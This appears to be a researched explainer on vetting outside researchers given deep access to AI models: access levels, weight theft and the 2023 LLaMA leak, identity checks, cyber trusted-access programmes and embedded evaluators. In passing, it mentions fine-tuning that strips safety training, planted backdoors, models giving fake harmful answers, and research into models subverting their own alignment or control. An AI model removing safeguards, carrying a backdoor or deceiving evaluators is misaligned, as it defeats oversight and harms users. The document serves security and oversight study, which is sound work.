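# Identity checks, background checks and security clearance for outside researchers given deep access to AI models

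## What deep access to a model is and why researchers are screened for it

Deep access to an AI model goes beyond ordinary querying. It lets a person read the model's internal values, retrain it, or work inside its developer's systems. Outside researchers, who do not work for the developer, do some of the safety research that needs this access. An AI company or a government may screen them before letting them in. Screening can be as light as confirming a name and a university email address, or as heavy as a security clearance, a government's formal decision that a person may see information of a given sensitivity. Every check takes time and turns some people away. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the access would let a person do and whether checking the person can prevent the harm in question.

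### Weights, activations, fine-tuning

A language model consists of an architecture, which is its design, and weights, which are numbers. The largest version of LLaMA, which Meta offered to researchers in 2023, has 65 billion weights. In training, the developer runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient gives the direction for each weight.

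The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware without the developer monitoring its use. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's readiness for AI threats, says weights need guarding because they are the product of expensive computing power, data and algorithmic work, and a thief may get the use of the whole model for a tiny fraction of what that work cost.

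Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while it processes an input. They differ with every input, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so researchers examine activations to find out what the model is computing at a given moment.

Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour, including any refusals the developer has trained into it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

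An evaluation is a structured test of a model. It might check whether the model could help someone build a weapon, whether it deceives its users, or whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to bypass them.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels for describing an outside evaluator's access to a model. Four months later, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopted them for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank.

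| Level | What the researcher can see | What the researcher can change | A study that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box (AL1) | Outputs for any chosen input, sometimes the model's written reasoning | Nothing inside the model | Ask a version without refusal training for help with an attack, to find the ceiling of its ability |
| Grey-box (AL2) | Also the probability of each possible next word, and some activations | Behaviour, through fine-tuning on the researcher's own data | Fine-tune the model and test whether suppressed abilities return |
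| White-box (AL3) | All activations and gradients; for Hurel and colleagues also weights, architecture and training data | Internal states, and the objective that training pursues | Test whether the activations encode a user's politics |

With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the outputs, as any customer does, but the developer may provide a version of the model that customers don't get. Charnock and colleagues include in this level querying a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers want such a model because refusals hide what a model can do. A dishonest tester might want it for real help with a cyberattack, so even shallow access can be harmful.

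Safety training often leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights even when that knowledge no longer appears in the model's answers. In a typical grey-box study, a researcher tests the model for this knowledge, fine-tunes it, and tests it again to learn what an attacker could get out of it after similar tampering.

Casper and colleagues illustrate white-box work with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the person it is talking to. For example, a model might answer conservatives and liberals differently. A tester who can only query the model may collect any number of conversations in which it does not, but it could still do so in the next one. A tester who can also see the model's activations, its internal values, can train a small classifier to guess from them alone which politics the user has revealed. If no classifier can do it, there is much better reason to think that the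 model will not pander in this way, although the methods for reading activations are still imperfect. *SysAdmin* (2026) cites a study by Panfilov and colleagues that combined white-box methods with multiple-choice tests and found that models instructed to help with harmful requests sometimes gave convincing but fake harmful answers. A tester who saw only the answers could easily mistake the fakes for real ability.

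Papers define these access levels differently. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues reserve that level for researchers who write their own training objective. Charnock and colleagues classify access to a model's unedited reasoning as black-box, while Hurel and colleagues classify it as grey-box. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" therefore needs to list what that includes.

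The labels also obscure whether a researcher can take the weights away, which matters more for screening. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when a researcher can run any analysis through an interface but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Such a researcher can learn nearly as much as someone who has the weights, but can steal far less. Some information can still leak. Charnock and colleagues cite work that recovered details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities.

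Part of the argument for access deeper than querying is that a finite number of queries can prove a failure exists but never that none does. Testers also mostly find the failures they think to look for, and query-only (black-box) methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Deeper access also lets outsiders check a company's safety claims instead of having to trust them. Even so, black-box access is typical of most current third-party evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

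Black-box access may be enough for many purposes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, says it carries less risk than deeper access, and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Three co-authors of the Casper paper worked at Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that stands to receive the access the paper recommends. The paper's point about finite queries holds regardless, but it does not show that every audit needs the weights. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the depth of access to the stakes, with black-box access for a minor update and white-box access for a model whose abilities have increased sharply.

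### What could go wrong

A person with deep access might do harm on purpose or by mistake, or someone else might use their login to do harm.

Deliberate harm includes theft and tampering. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how someone who obtains the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. Someone who can write to the weights could plant a backdoor or weaken a safeguard, and if the developer then deploys that copy, every later user gets the altered model. Hurel and colleagues rate write access as the riskiest kind of access.

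It is hard to judge how likely any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor, because competitors keep trying to hire them. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. The charge is unproven, and *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) quotes the company as saying it has no indication that he took weights.

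Researchers can expose sensitive material by accident. A researcher might leave a weight file in badly configured cloud storage. An evaluator who works for several developers might unknowingly carry one company's methods to another. Hurel and colleagues describe how an Anthropic contractor left a folder publicly accessible. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that anyone misused it.

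An attacker who steals an honest person's credentials can use the access that person was approved for. In August 2025 attackers took the login tokens of Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to extract large volumes of data. A case from April 2026 is closer to AI research. Members of a private online forum reached Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then in limited testing, reportedly through the credentials of a member who worked for an evaluation contractor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. Because the holder of the credentials belonged to the group, they may not have been stolen. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

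Screening people mainly guards against deliberate harm. Hurel and colleagues list security screening of personnel as a countermeasure to model theft, and vetting of third parties as a countermeasure to weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to cause real damage. They recommend security training and protected working environments against accidents, and multifactor login and hardware keys against stolen credentials. They based these pairings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project that Google supported, and not on a count of incidents. The pairings still seem sound, because a researcher with a spotless record can misconfigure a server, and a thief who logs in under her name gets the access she was cleared for. Even against deliberate harm, screening helps only to the extent that a person's identity, past and ties predict their behaviour.

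### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta's LLaMA is the best-known case of a developer giving weights to approved outsiders and losing control of them. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) offered the model under a noncommercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, and Meta decided on each application individually. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the files on BitTorrent, a network in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but the torrents multiplied. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole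 of the Brookings Institution said Meta had ended up in the worst position, because the model was still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

In June 2023, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved for access to the model, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers and letting researchers query it there.

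Meta's announcement named the groups eligible for LLaMA but gave no selection criteria. The company told Vice that it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier models, so the nearest guide is the process for one of those, OPT-175B. For OPT, Meta (2022) gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from an address at a university or industry laboratory, and described their planned research in detail. Staff checked each form by hand for accuracy and consistency before sending a download link. By July 2022, more than 4,500 people and institutions had applied and 668 entities had access.

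Checks of this kind can establish that an applicant is probably a working researcher, but they give little sign of whether the applicant will pass the weights to a friend or keep them on a safe machine. A single leak matters because leaked weights cannot be recalled. If each of *n* recipients has an independent probability *p* of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 668 recipients, the number who received OPT, the chance is about 49% even if only one recipient in a thousand would leak. Holding it to 5% would require recipients of whom fewer than one in 13,000 would leak. It is hard to imagine a background check that sorts people so finely.

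The reporting does not make clear who supplied the files. Meta said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", which may indicate false applications, but an approved researcher could also have passed the weights on. Hurel and colleagues classify the case as accidental exposure. That is accurate for Meta, which never meant to publish the files, but whoever uploaded them chose to do so. The remedy depends on the cause, because identity verification is meant to catch false applicants, while a real researcher who believes in open models and has no record of wrongdoing would pass most checks on people.

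*BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper on a financial language model from the month of the leak, warned that giving only selected researchers access does not guarantee against leaks. In July 2023, Meta released the leaked model's successor, *Llama 2* (2023), openly for research and commercial use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) again proposes that developers let only credentialed researchers download certain powerful models. It also proposes controlled environments in which researchers have no direct access to the raw weights.

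### The checks a researcher may meet

Several kinds of control are now in use or under discussion, and applicants subject to more than one usually go through them in roughly this order. Identity verification confirms that the applicant is a real person and is who they claim to be. A background check covers their employment, references, criminal record and sometimes finances. Questions about foreign and financial ties are meant to identify anyone who could pay or pressure the applicant to misuse the access. A security clearance, which only a government can grant, applies when the work involves government secrets.

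The last of the five measures restricts how approved researchers work. The developer may confine the research to a secure enclave, a controlled environment where researchers can work on sensitive material but cannot take it away. This is the only one of the five that could have kept LLaMA's weights under Meta's control after Meta had approved the wrong person.

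## Identity verification: establishing who the applicant is

Identity verification comes before the other checks because they depend on it. A clean criminal record is useless if it belongs to someone other than the applicant. Verification establishes only who the applicant is, not whether they deserve trust.

AI companies now run identity checks on a large scale, mostly for cybersecurity work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each give approved users models that refuse fewer security-related requests. None of these programmes gives users the model's weights, but their rules are the best available guide to the checks an applicant for deeper access would probably face first.

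### The steps of a check

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a widely used standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide identity checks into resolution (collecting enough information to single out one person), validation (confirming that the documents and details are genuine) and verification (confirming that the documents belong to the applicant). Online, the applicant usually starts by photographing a passport or driving licence with a phone. Because a forger can easily edit an uploaded file, NIST requires live capture, in which the software takes the picture during the session and looks for signs that a physical document is in front of the camera. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* likewise excludes scans, screenshots and photocopies.

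Software then examines the document's layout and security features and compares its barcode or machine-readable lines with the printed text. The provider also looks up the applicant's details in a reliable source, such as the issuing authority's records. Modern passports allow a stronger test because their chips hold data digitally signed by the issuing state. A forger who alters the data cannot produce a valid new signature without the state's private key.

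For the face match, the applicant takes a selfie and an algorithm scores how closely it resembles the portrait on the document. A score above a fixed threshold counts as a match. A lower threshold lets in more impostors (false matches), and a higher one turns away more genuine applicants (false non-matches). An accompanying liveness test looks for evidence that a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photograph, a mask or a replayed video. Some versions require the applicant to move, while others only analyse the image.

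Sanctions screening compares the applicant's name with government lists of people and organisations that companies may not do business with. It is part of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to establish who their clients are and whether they may serve them. NIST's guidelines do not cover this kind of eligibility. OpenAI has used Persona, an identity-verification company, to screen for sanctions, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*.

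An applicant who claims to work for a university or company must also show that they work there. Replying from an address at the institution's domain shows that the applicant controls a mailbox there, but not what their job is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an organisation to supply its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic advises applicants to support their claims with links to public registries or certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

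The last step binds the verified person to an account. Passwords do this poorly because a fake login page can capture them. A hardware security key holds a private cryptographic key that never leaves the device. At login, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it. The signature works only for the site where the user registered the device, so a fake page gets nothing it can reuse. NIST also requires the provider to notify the applicant at a confirmed address or phone number once the identity check is complete, which gives a victim of identity theft a chance to object.

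### What NIST's assurance levels require

NIST released the current revision of its standard, SP 800-63-4, on 1 August 2025 and describes it as the first major revision since 2017 (NIST, 2025). The standard sets three identity assurance levels (IALs), primarily for online government services. The table summarizes the rules in NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* and the purposes NIST gives for each level.

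| Level | Evidence | How the applicant proves ownership of it | Setting | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, of fair strength or better | For example, by returning a code sent to a linked address; automated face matching is optional | Online or in person, with or without staff | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong piece, two strong, or one superior | Face match, comparison by trained staff, a mailed code, or login to a linked account | Same as IAL1 | Basic forgery, stolen documents, simple deception of staff |
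| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | Comparison of the face or another biometric with the strongest piece; the provider also keeps a biometric sample | In person, or at a kiosk under live supervision | Advanced forgery and theft, and later denial by the applicant |

Student cards, corporate identity cards and phone accounts are examples of fair evidence. An ordinary driving licence is strong evidence. A passport with a chip can be superior evidence, but only if the provider verifies the digital signature. Otherwise it is strong evidence at most.

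Anthropic asks individuals for one government photo ID and may ask for a selfie. If Persona, which runs the check, only photographs the document, that counts as one piece of strong evidence, which is enough for IAL1 but not IAL2. To reach IAL2, Persona would have to read the passport's chip or collect more evidence, such as proof of a phone account. IAL3 is impractical for thousands of online users, but it would add little burden for an embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access like an employee's, if they have to come to the office anyway.

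### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. A request to a model often does not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to repair the code or attack it. Refusing all such requests obstructs defenders, so OpenAI began to consider who was asking. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process, and security teams that needed even more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme.

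On 14 April OpenAI added further tiers and said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives strong KYC and identity verification as examples of objective criteria for access, and says OpenAI wants to automate such decisions over time. The highest tiers included access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with Anthropic, which then gave only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced that the US and British government AI institutes had received GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

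OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives examples that may show what approval changed in practice. In one, a user asks for a working exploit for a published software flaw. The default GPT-5.5 refuses. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit but declines to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the exploit and runs it against the target. OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

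OpenAI now runs the programme under the name Daybreak, with two approved tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. According to OpenAI's current help page, it reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation also has Red approval. Red is for vulnerability research and authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. It reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval.

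Users in both tiers get black-box access to a less guarded model. They send requests to servers that OpenAI or a cloud partner runs and do not receive the weights, and some safeguards remain even under Red. OpenAI can cut off a user who abuses this access, but it could not cut off someone who had a copy of the weights, so a check that is adequate for Daybreak may be far too weak for people who receive weights.

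Individuals can apply only for Blue. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that Persona verifies them through a government ID check, KYC checks and an assessment of signals such as the health of their device. They also need a paid plan and a hardware security key. OpenAI announced that members without a passkey (a login credential) stored on such a key would return to ordinary access from 1 September 2026, but its troubleshooting page now gives existing users a deadline of 1 October. A passkey saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager does not qualify. Users who switch off the required account protection can lose approval and have to verify again.

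Organisations apply once, through an administrator who decides which employees get access. OpenAI may verify the organisation as a whole without checking each user's identity documents. In May, OpenAI let organisations attest that their own login systems resisted phishing, as an alternative to its account-security programme. So Red, the more permissive tier, relies largely on employers to know who their staff are. Employers often know their staff better than OpenAI could through an online ID check, but an impostor who gets hired may then receive access without going through OpenAI's checks.

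### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic's programme has a similar structure, though Anthropic spells out more of the evidence it asks for. Individuals can get Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers. Red Team Access, for authorised attacks, and Specialized Access, for testing critical systems such as power grids, are open only to organisations. An in-house red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses) must document its employer's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

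Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reported more than 650 partners, with priority given to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicant organisations, covering their security history and record of ethical operations, but does not mention document checks for individual users.

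| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Google Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route for individuals | Blue tier only | Defense Access only | None described |
| Identity check on individuals | Government ID, KYC checks, device signals | Physical government ID, possibly a live selfie | None described |
| Check on organisations | Review of the organisation, its security work and intended use | Business registration, plus proof of expertise for Red Team Access | Background check on the organisation |
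| Who chooses the users | The organisation's administrator | The administrator, up to 75 people for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access | The organisation, from its internal security teams |
| Login protection | Hardware key for individuals | Multi-factor login; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 for Defense Access, already so for higher tiers | Phishing-resistant multi-factor login |

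An independent researcher can enter two of the three programmes, but only at the lowest approved tier. Universities may apply to Anthropic as organisations, and Google permits its partners to do academic research. All three companies designed these rules for security professionals. A genuine researcher who studies deception in models could have no penetration-testing certificate or bug-bounty record. A programme for deep access would need to accept other proof of competence, such as publications or a host institution's confirmation of the project.

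### Measured error rates

NIST limits the error rates of the automated parts of an identity check. Document-checking software may accept at most 10% of fraudulent documents and reject at most 10% of genuine ones. Face-matching algorithms may wrongly match at most one in 10,000 impostor comparisons and wrongly reject at most one in 100 genuine comparisons. Liveness tests must let through fewer than 7% of impostor attacks.

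The document limit is very loose. If the errors were independent, a system at the limits for both documents and faces would pass a genuine applicant on the first try about 89% of the time (0.90 × 0.99). Most of the failures would come from the document check. Many of those rejected would pass on a retry, but not someone whose document the software consistently misreads.

Many products miss even this standard. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven document-checking systems with identity documents from Maryland and California and with fraudulent ones. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that one system met the target for false acceptances, another met the target for false rejections, and none met both. DHS anonymised the systems, so the results do not show how well Persona's software works. In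 an earlier DHS test of 12 systems, accuracy depended on which state had issued the document and which phone took the picture. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* traces NIST's 10% limit to DHS's recommendations from that work.

Face matching works better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers. Ten met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Impostors who resemble the document's owner remain a problem, and a thief with many stolen documents can choose one with a similar face. Paravision's press release *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* says that only Paravision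 kept false matches below 0.01% against impostors of similar demographics.

Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In a large NIST evaluation from 2019, Patrick Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False rejection rates varied less, often by a factor below three. A high false match rate for a group makes its members' stolen documents easier to use, and a high false rejection rate keeps its members out. Algorithms have improved since then, and NIST now requires that performance for any group defined by sex, age or skin tone be no more than 25% worse than for the whole population. For example, if the overall false rejection rate is 0.6%, no group's rate may exceed 0.75%.

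Idemia says its liveness product caught every spoofing attempt in each gender, race and skin-tone group in a DHS test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. This result does not show how often the product rejected genuine users in each group.

Some genuine applicants fail before they reach the face match. Anthropic does not accept expired or damaged documents, temporary paper IDs, digital driving licences or student cards, so a researcher who has only a temporary paper document while waiting for a new passport would fail. NIST lists others who may also have trouble, including people whose names have changed, whose names do not fit a database's format, or whose records contain errors from an earlier identity theft. It recommends alternatives for them, including trained referees to decide unusual cases and references to vouch for applicants. References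 seem practical in research, since most applicants have a supervisor or co-author whom the developer can identify independently.

Companies differ in whether applicants can get a decision from a person. Anthropic lets people who have used up their verification attempts contact its staff. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed Blue access from some individuals because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Privacy law also limits the collection and storage of face images.

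### Forgeries, borrowed identities and hired impostors

A forger can put his own photograph on a document that carries someone else's details. The face match will not catch this, because his selfie matches the portrait. Detecting the forgery depends on the authenticity test and on whether the provider can compare the portrait with the issuer's records. A fraudster can also use a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details into a person who does not exist. The main defence is looking up the details in an authoritative source, although a patient fraudster may have built up records under the invented name.

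Generative AI has made forged images cheaper and more convincing. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds fabricated pictures or video into the verification software. NIST says every kind of remote check is vulnerable to this in some way, including a live video call with trained staff. It requires providers to look for virtual cameras and signs of manipulation, and to have staff ask applicants to make unpredictable movements during video calls. NIST acknowledges that live capture and liveness tests cannot stop every such attack. Reading a passport's signed chip makes forging the document much harder, but an attacker may still use a stolen passport and fake the owner's face.

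A real person can pass every identity check without forging anything, then sell or lend the account. A hardware key stops a remote thief who has only the password, but the owner can still hand over the key or log in for the buyer or borrower. OpenAI prohibits sharing and resale. Its separate check for organisations that use its API lets each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days, which limits how many accounts one willing person can open. Once an account is active, the developer has to look for changes in how it is used. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, which makes casual lending harder.

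North Korean remote workers have shown that a stolen identity can get someone through hiring checks. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed that it had hired one as a software engineer. He used an American's stolen identity and an AI-altered photograph, and went through four video interviews. His background check came back clean because it covered the person whose identity he was using. KnowBe4 caught him when the laptop it had sent him began loading malware, and said he had gained no access to its data.

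These workers often rely on helpers inside the United States. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to 102 months in prison for helping North Koreans get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies, in a scheme that used 68 stolen identities. She kept the employers' laptops in her home so that workers connecting to them from abroad appeared to be in the United States.

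The same method could work against an AI evaluator or a university laboratory that hires remotely. The impostor would apply for an ordinary research job and then receive model access through the employer's approval. The employer could defeat most versions of the scheme by checking a passport in person and comparing it with the face of the person who turns up for work, especially if it handed over the laptop and security key at the same meeting. Few people need deep access at any one developer, so the cost of these checks seems modest next to the value of the weights. They would be hardest on researchers who live far from the developer or cannot get a visa.

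Someone who uses their own passport and intends to misuse the model will pass all of these checks. Identification can still deter such a person, because the developer knows whom to ban, sue or report to the police. The deterrent is weaker for someone who can go to a country that will not prosecute, or who believes that releasing the weights is right and accepts the consequences.

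## Background checks and insider-risk screening by AI companies and evaluators

Many employers check an applicant's background after confirming their identity. This is usually part of a wider effort to reduce insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or by mistake. AI companies publish little about how they check outside researchers, while evaluation organisations have published somewhat more about how they check their own staff.

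### What a commercial background check covers

An American employer usually buys background checks from a screening company such as Checkr or HireRight. The applicant consents in writing and supplies a name, date of birth and Social Security number. The screening company uses the number to find other names and past addresses, then uses those to decide which courts to search. County courts hold most American criminal records, and ordinary private employers have no complete national index to consult. Commercial databases that combine records from many places miss some counties and contain outdated entries, so a careful firm confirms any match with the court.

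The employer chooses which additional checks to pay for. Employment and education checks confirm dates, job titles and degrees. They are good at catching invented careers, but many former employers won't discuss conduct for fear of a lawsuit. Employers usually learn about an applicant's judgement and discretion through reference checks with former supervisors or colleagues, though the applicant normally picks the referees. Some employers also order a credit report, since heavy debt might make a person easier to bribe.

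How far back a background check goes depends on the place and the type of record. Under US federal law, screening companies may not report most arrests without conviction after seven years or bankruptcies after ten. These limits do not apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more, and federal law sets no limit for convictions. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally limits the reporting of convictions to seven years. In Britain, an ordinary employer can usually get only a basic check, which shows convictions that are not yet legally spent.

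A clean background check means the company found nothing in the places it searched. Coverage abroad is patchy, which matters because many researchers in the field have studied or worked in several countries. Private firms cannot search the files of intelligence services. They also have no record of a business the applicant has kept secret, a relative whom a foreign government is threatening, or an offence that nobody noticed.

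Criminal records may also be poor predictors of the harm in question. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of people who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems and found that 30% had been arrested before. *Cumulative Prevalence of Arrest From Ages 8 to 23 in a National Sample* (Brame and colleagues, 2012) estimated that between 25% and 41% of young Americans had been arrested by the age of 23. On these figures, an arrest record would barely change the odds that someone is a saboteur. The comparison is rough, because computing staff probably have fewer arrests than the general population and because sabotage differs from theft. *Insider Threat Study* found a more useful sign in events at work, which a check before hiring cannot detect. Most of the saboteurs acted after a setback there, such as a dismissal or a dispute.

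### METR's checks on its own staff

METR is a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, and developers sometimes give it access to unreleased ones. In a February 2026 account of its practices, METR says it conducts background and reference checks during hiring. It does not say which records it searches, how many years it covers, what would disqualify an applicant, or whether it ever repeats the checks.

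METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* adds that METR uses Checkr for the checks. Checkr sells packages of different depth, so knowing the vendor only slightly narrows down how thorough the checks are. For contractors, the corresponding control is a signed confidentiality agreement.

The document is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses an organisation's security controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date, and in a Type 2 report, whether they worked over a period of months. METR's report is Type 1, and the auditor, Insight Assurance, judged the controls as of 1 August 2025, when METR had about 30 staff. The report is therefore good evidence that METR had a rule requiring background checks on new employees, but weak evidence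 that METR always followed it. A developer that relies on an evaluator's hiring checks could reasonably ask for a Type 2 report, or for confirmation that each person it is about to give access has passed a check.

Under one rule in the report, METR allows up to three days to remove a former employee's access. That is normal for an office, but long when someone leaves angry and still has credentials for an unreleased model.

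Most of the practices METR describes concern what its staff learn and say after they are hired. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can generate or see its outputs, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in the conversation know which model it is. New employees get one-to-one training in which a colleague plays someone asking awkward questions. METR also warns staff that denying it has access to a certain model can be revealing, because a listener who hears enough denials can work out which models it does have. Betting on a prediction market about a topic on which METR has inside knowledge can also be revealing. Staff keep a log of lapses and near misses.

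These rules limit insider risk in a way that a background check cannot, because a dishonest employee can leak only what they have seen. They also protect against carelessness, which is probably more common than dishonesty. METR also monitors activity on its systems for signs of compromised accounts and unauthorised access to data.

Better vetting of staff would not have prevented either of the two security incidents that METR (2026) disclosed in August 2026, because both attacks came from outsiders. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

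### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators have mostly worked from their own offices, through a connection the developer set up. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some of them work inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the material would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions.

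Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes their access to internal tools as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

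Neither account mentions a background check on the six. They have presumably passed METR's hiring checks, though some may have done so years ago. One might expect a company that gives people employee-like access to run its employee checks on them, and Anthropic may well have done so. If it has, publishing that fact would have little downside and would give other developers a model to copy.

OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two are AI research organisations whose work includes studying what goes on inside models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as offering assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Access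 differs by organisation. METR, for instance, may generate outputs from checkpoints of one large training run, which does not require a copy of the weights.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. In December, Alex Meinke of Apollo said that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

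Transluce has been the most open about personal screening. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must review and approve each Transluce staff member before the six-week pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Approved staff work on site on OpenAI-provided devices. They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' unedited reasoning.

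| Arrangement | People and duration | Personal screening made public | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own hiring | About 30 staff in August 2025 | Background and reference checks | Records searched, years covered, any repeat checks |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | None reported beyond METR's hiring checks | Whether Anthropic checks or approves individuals |
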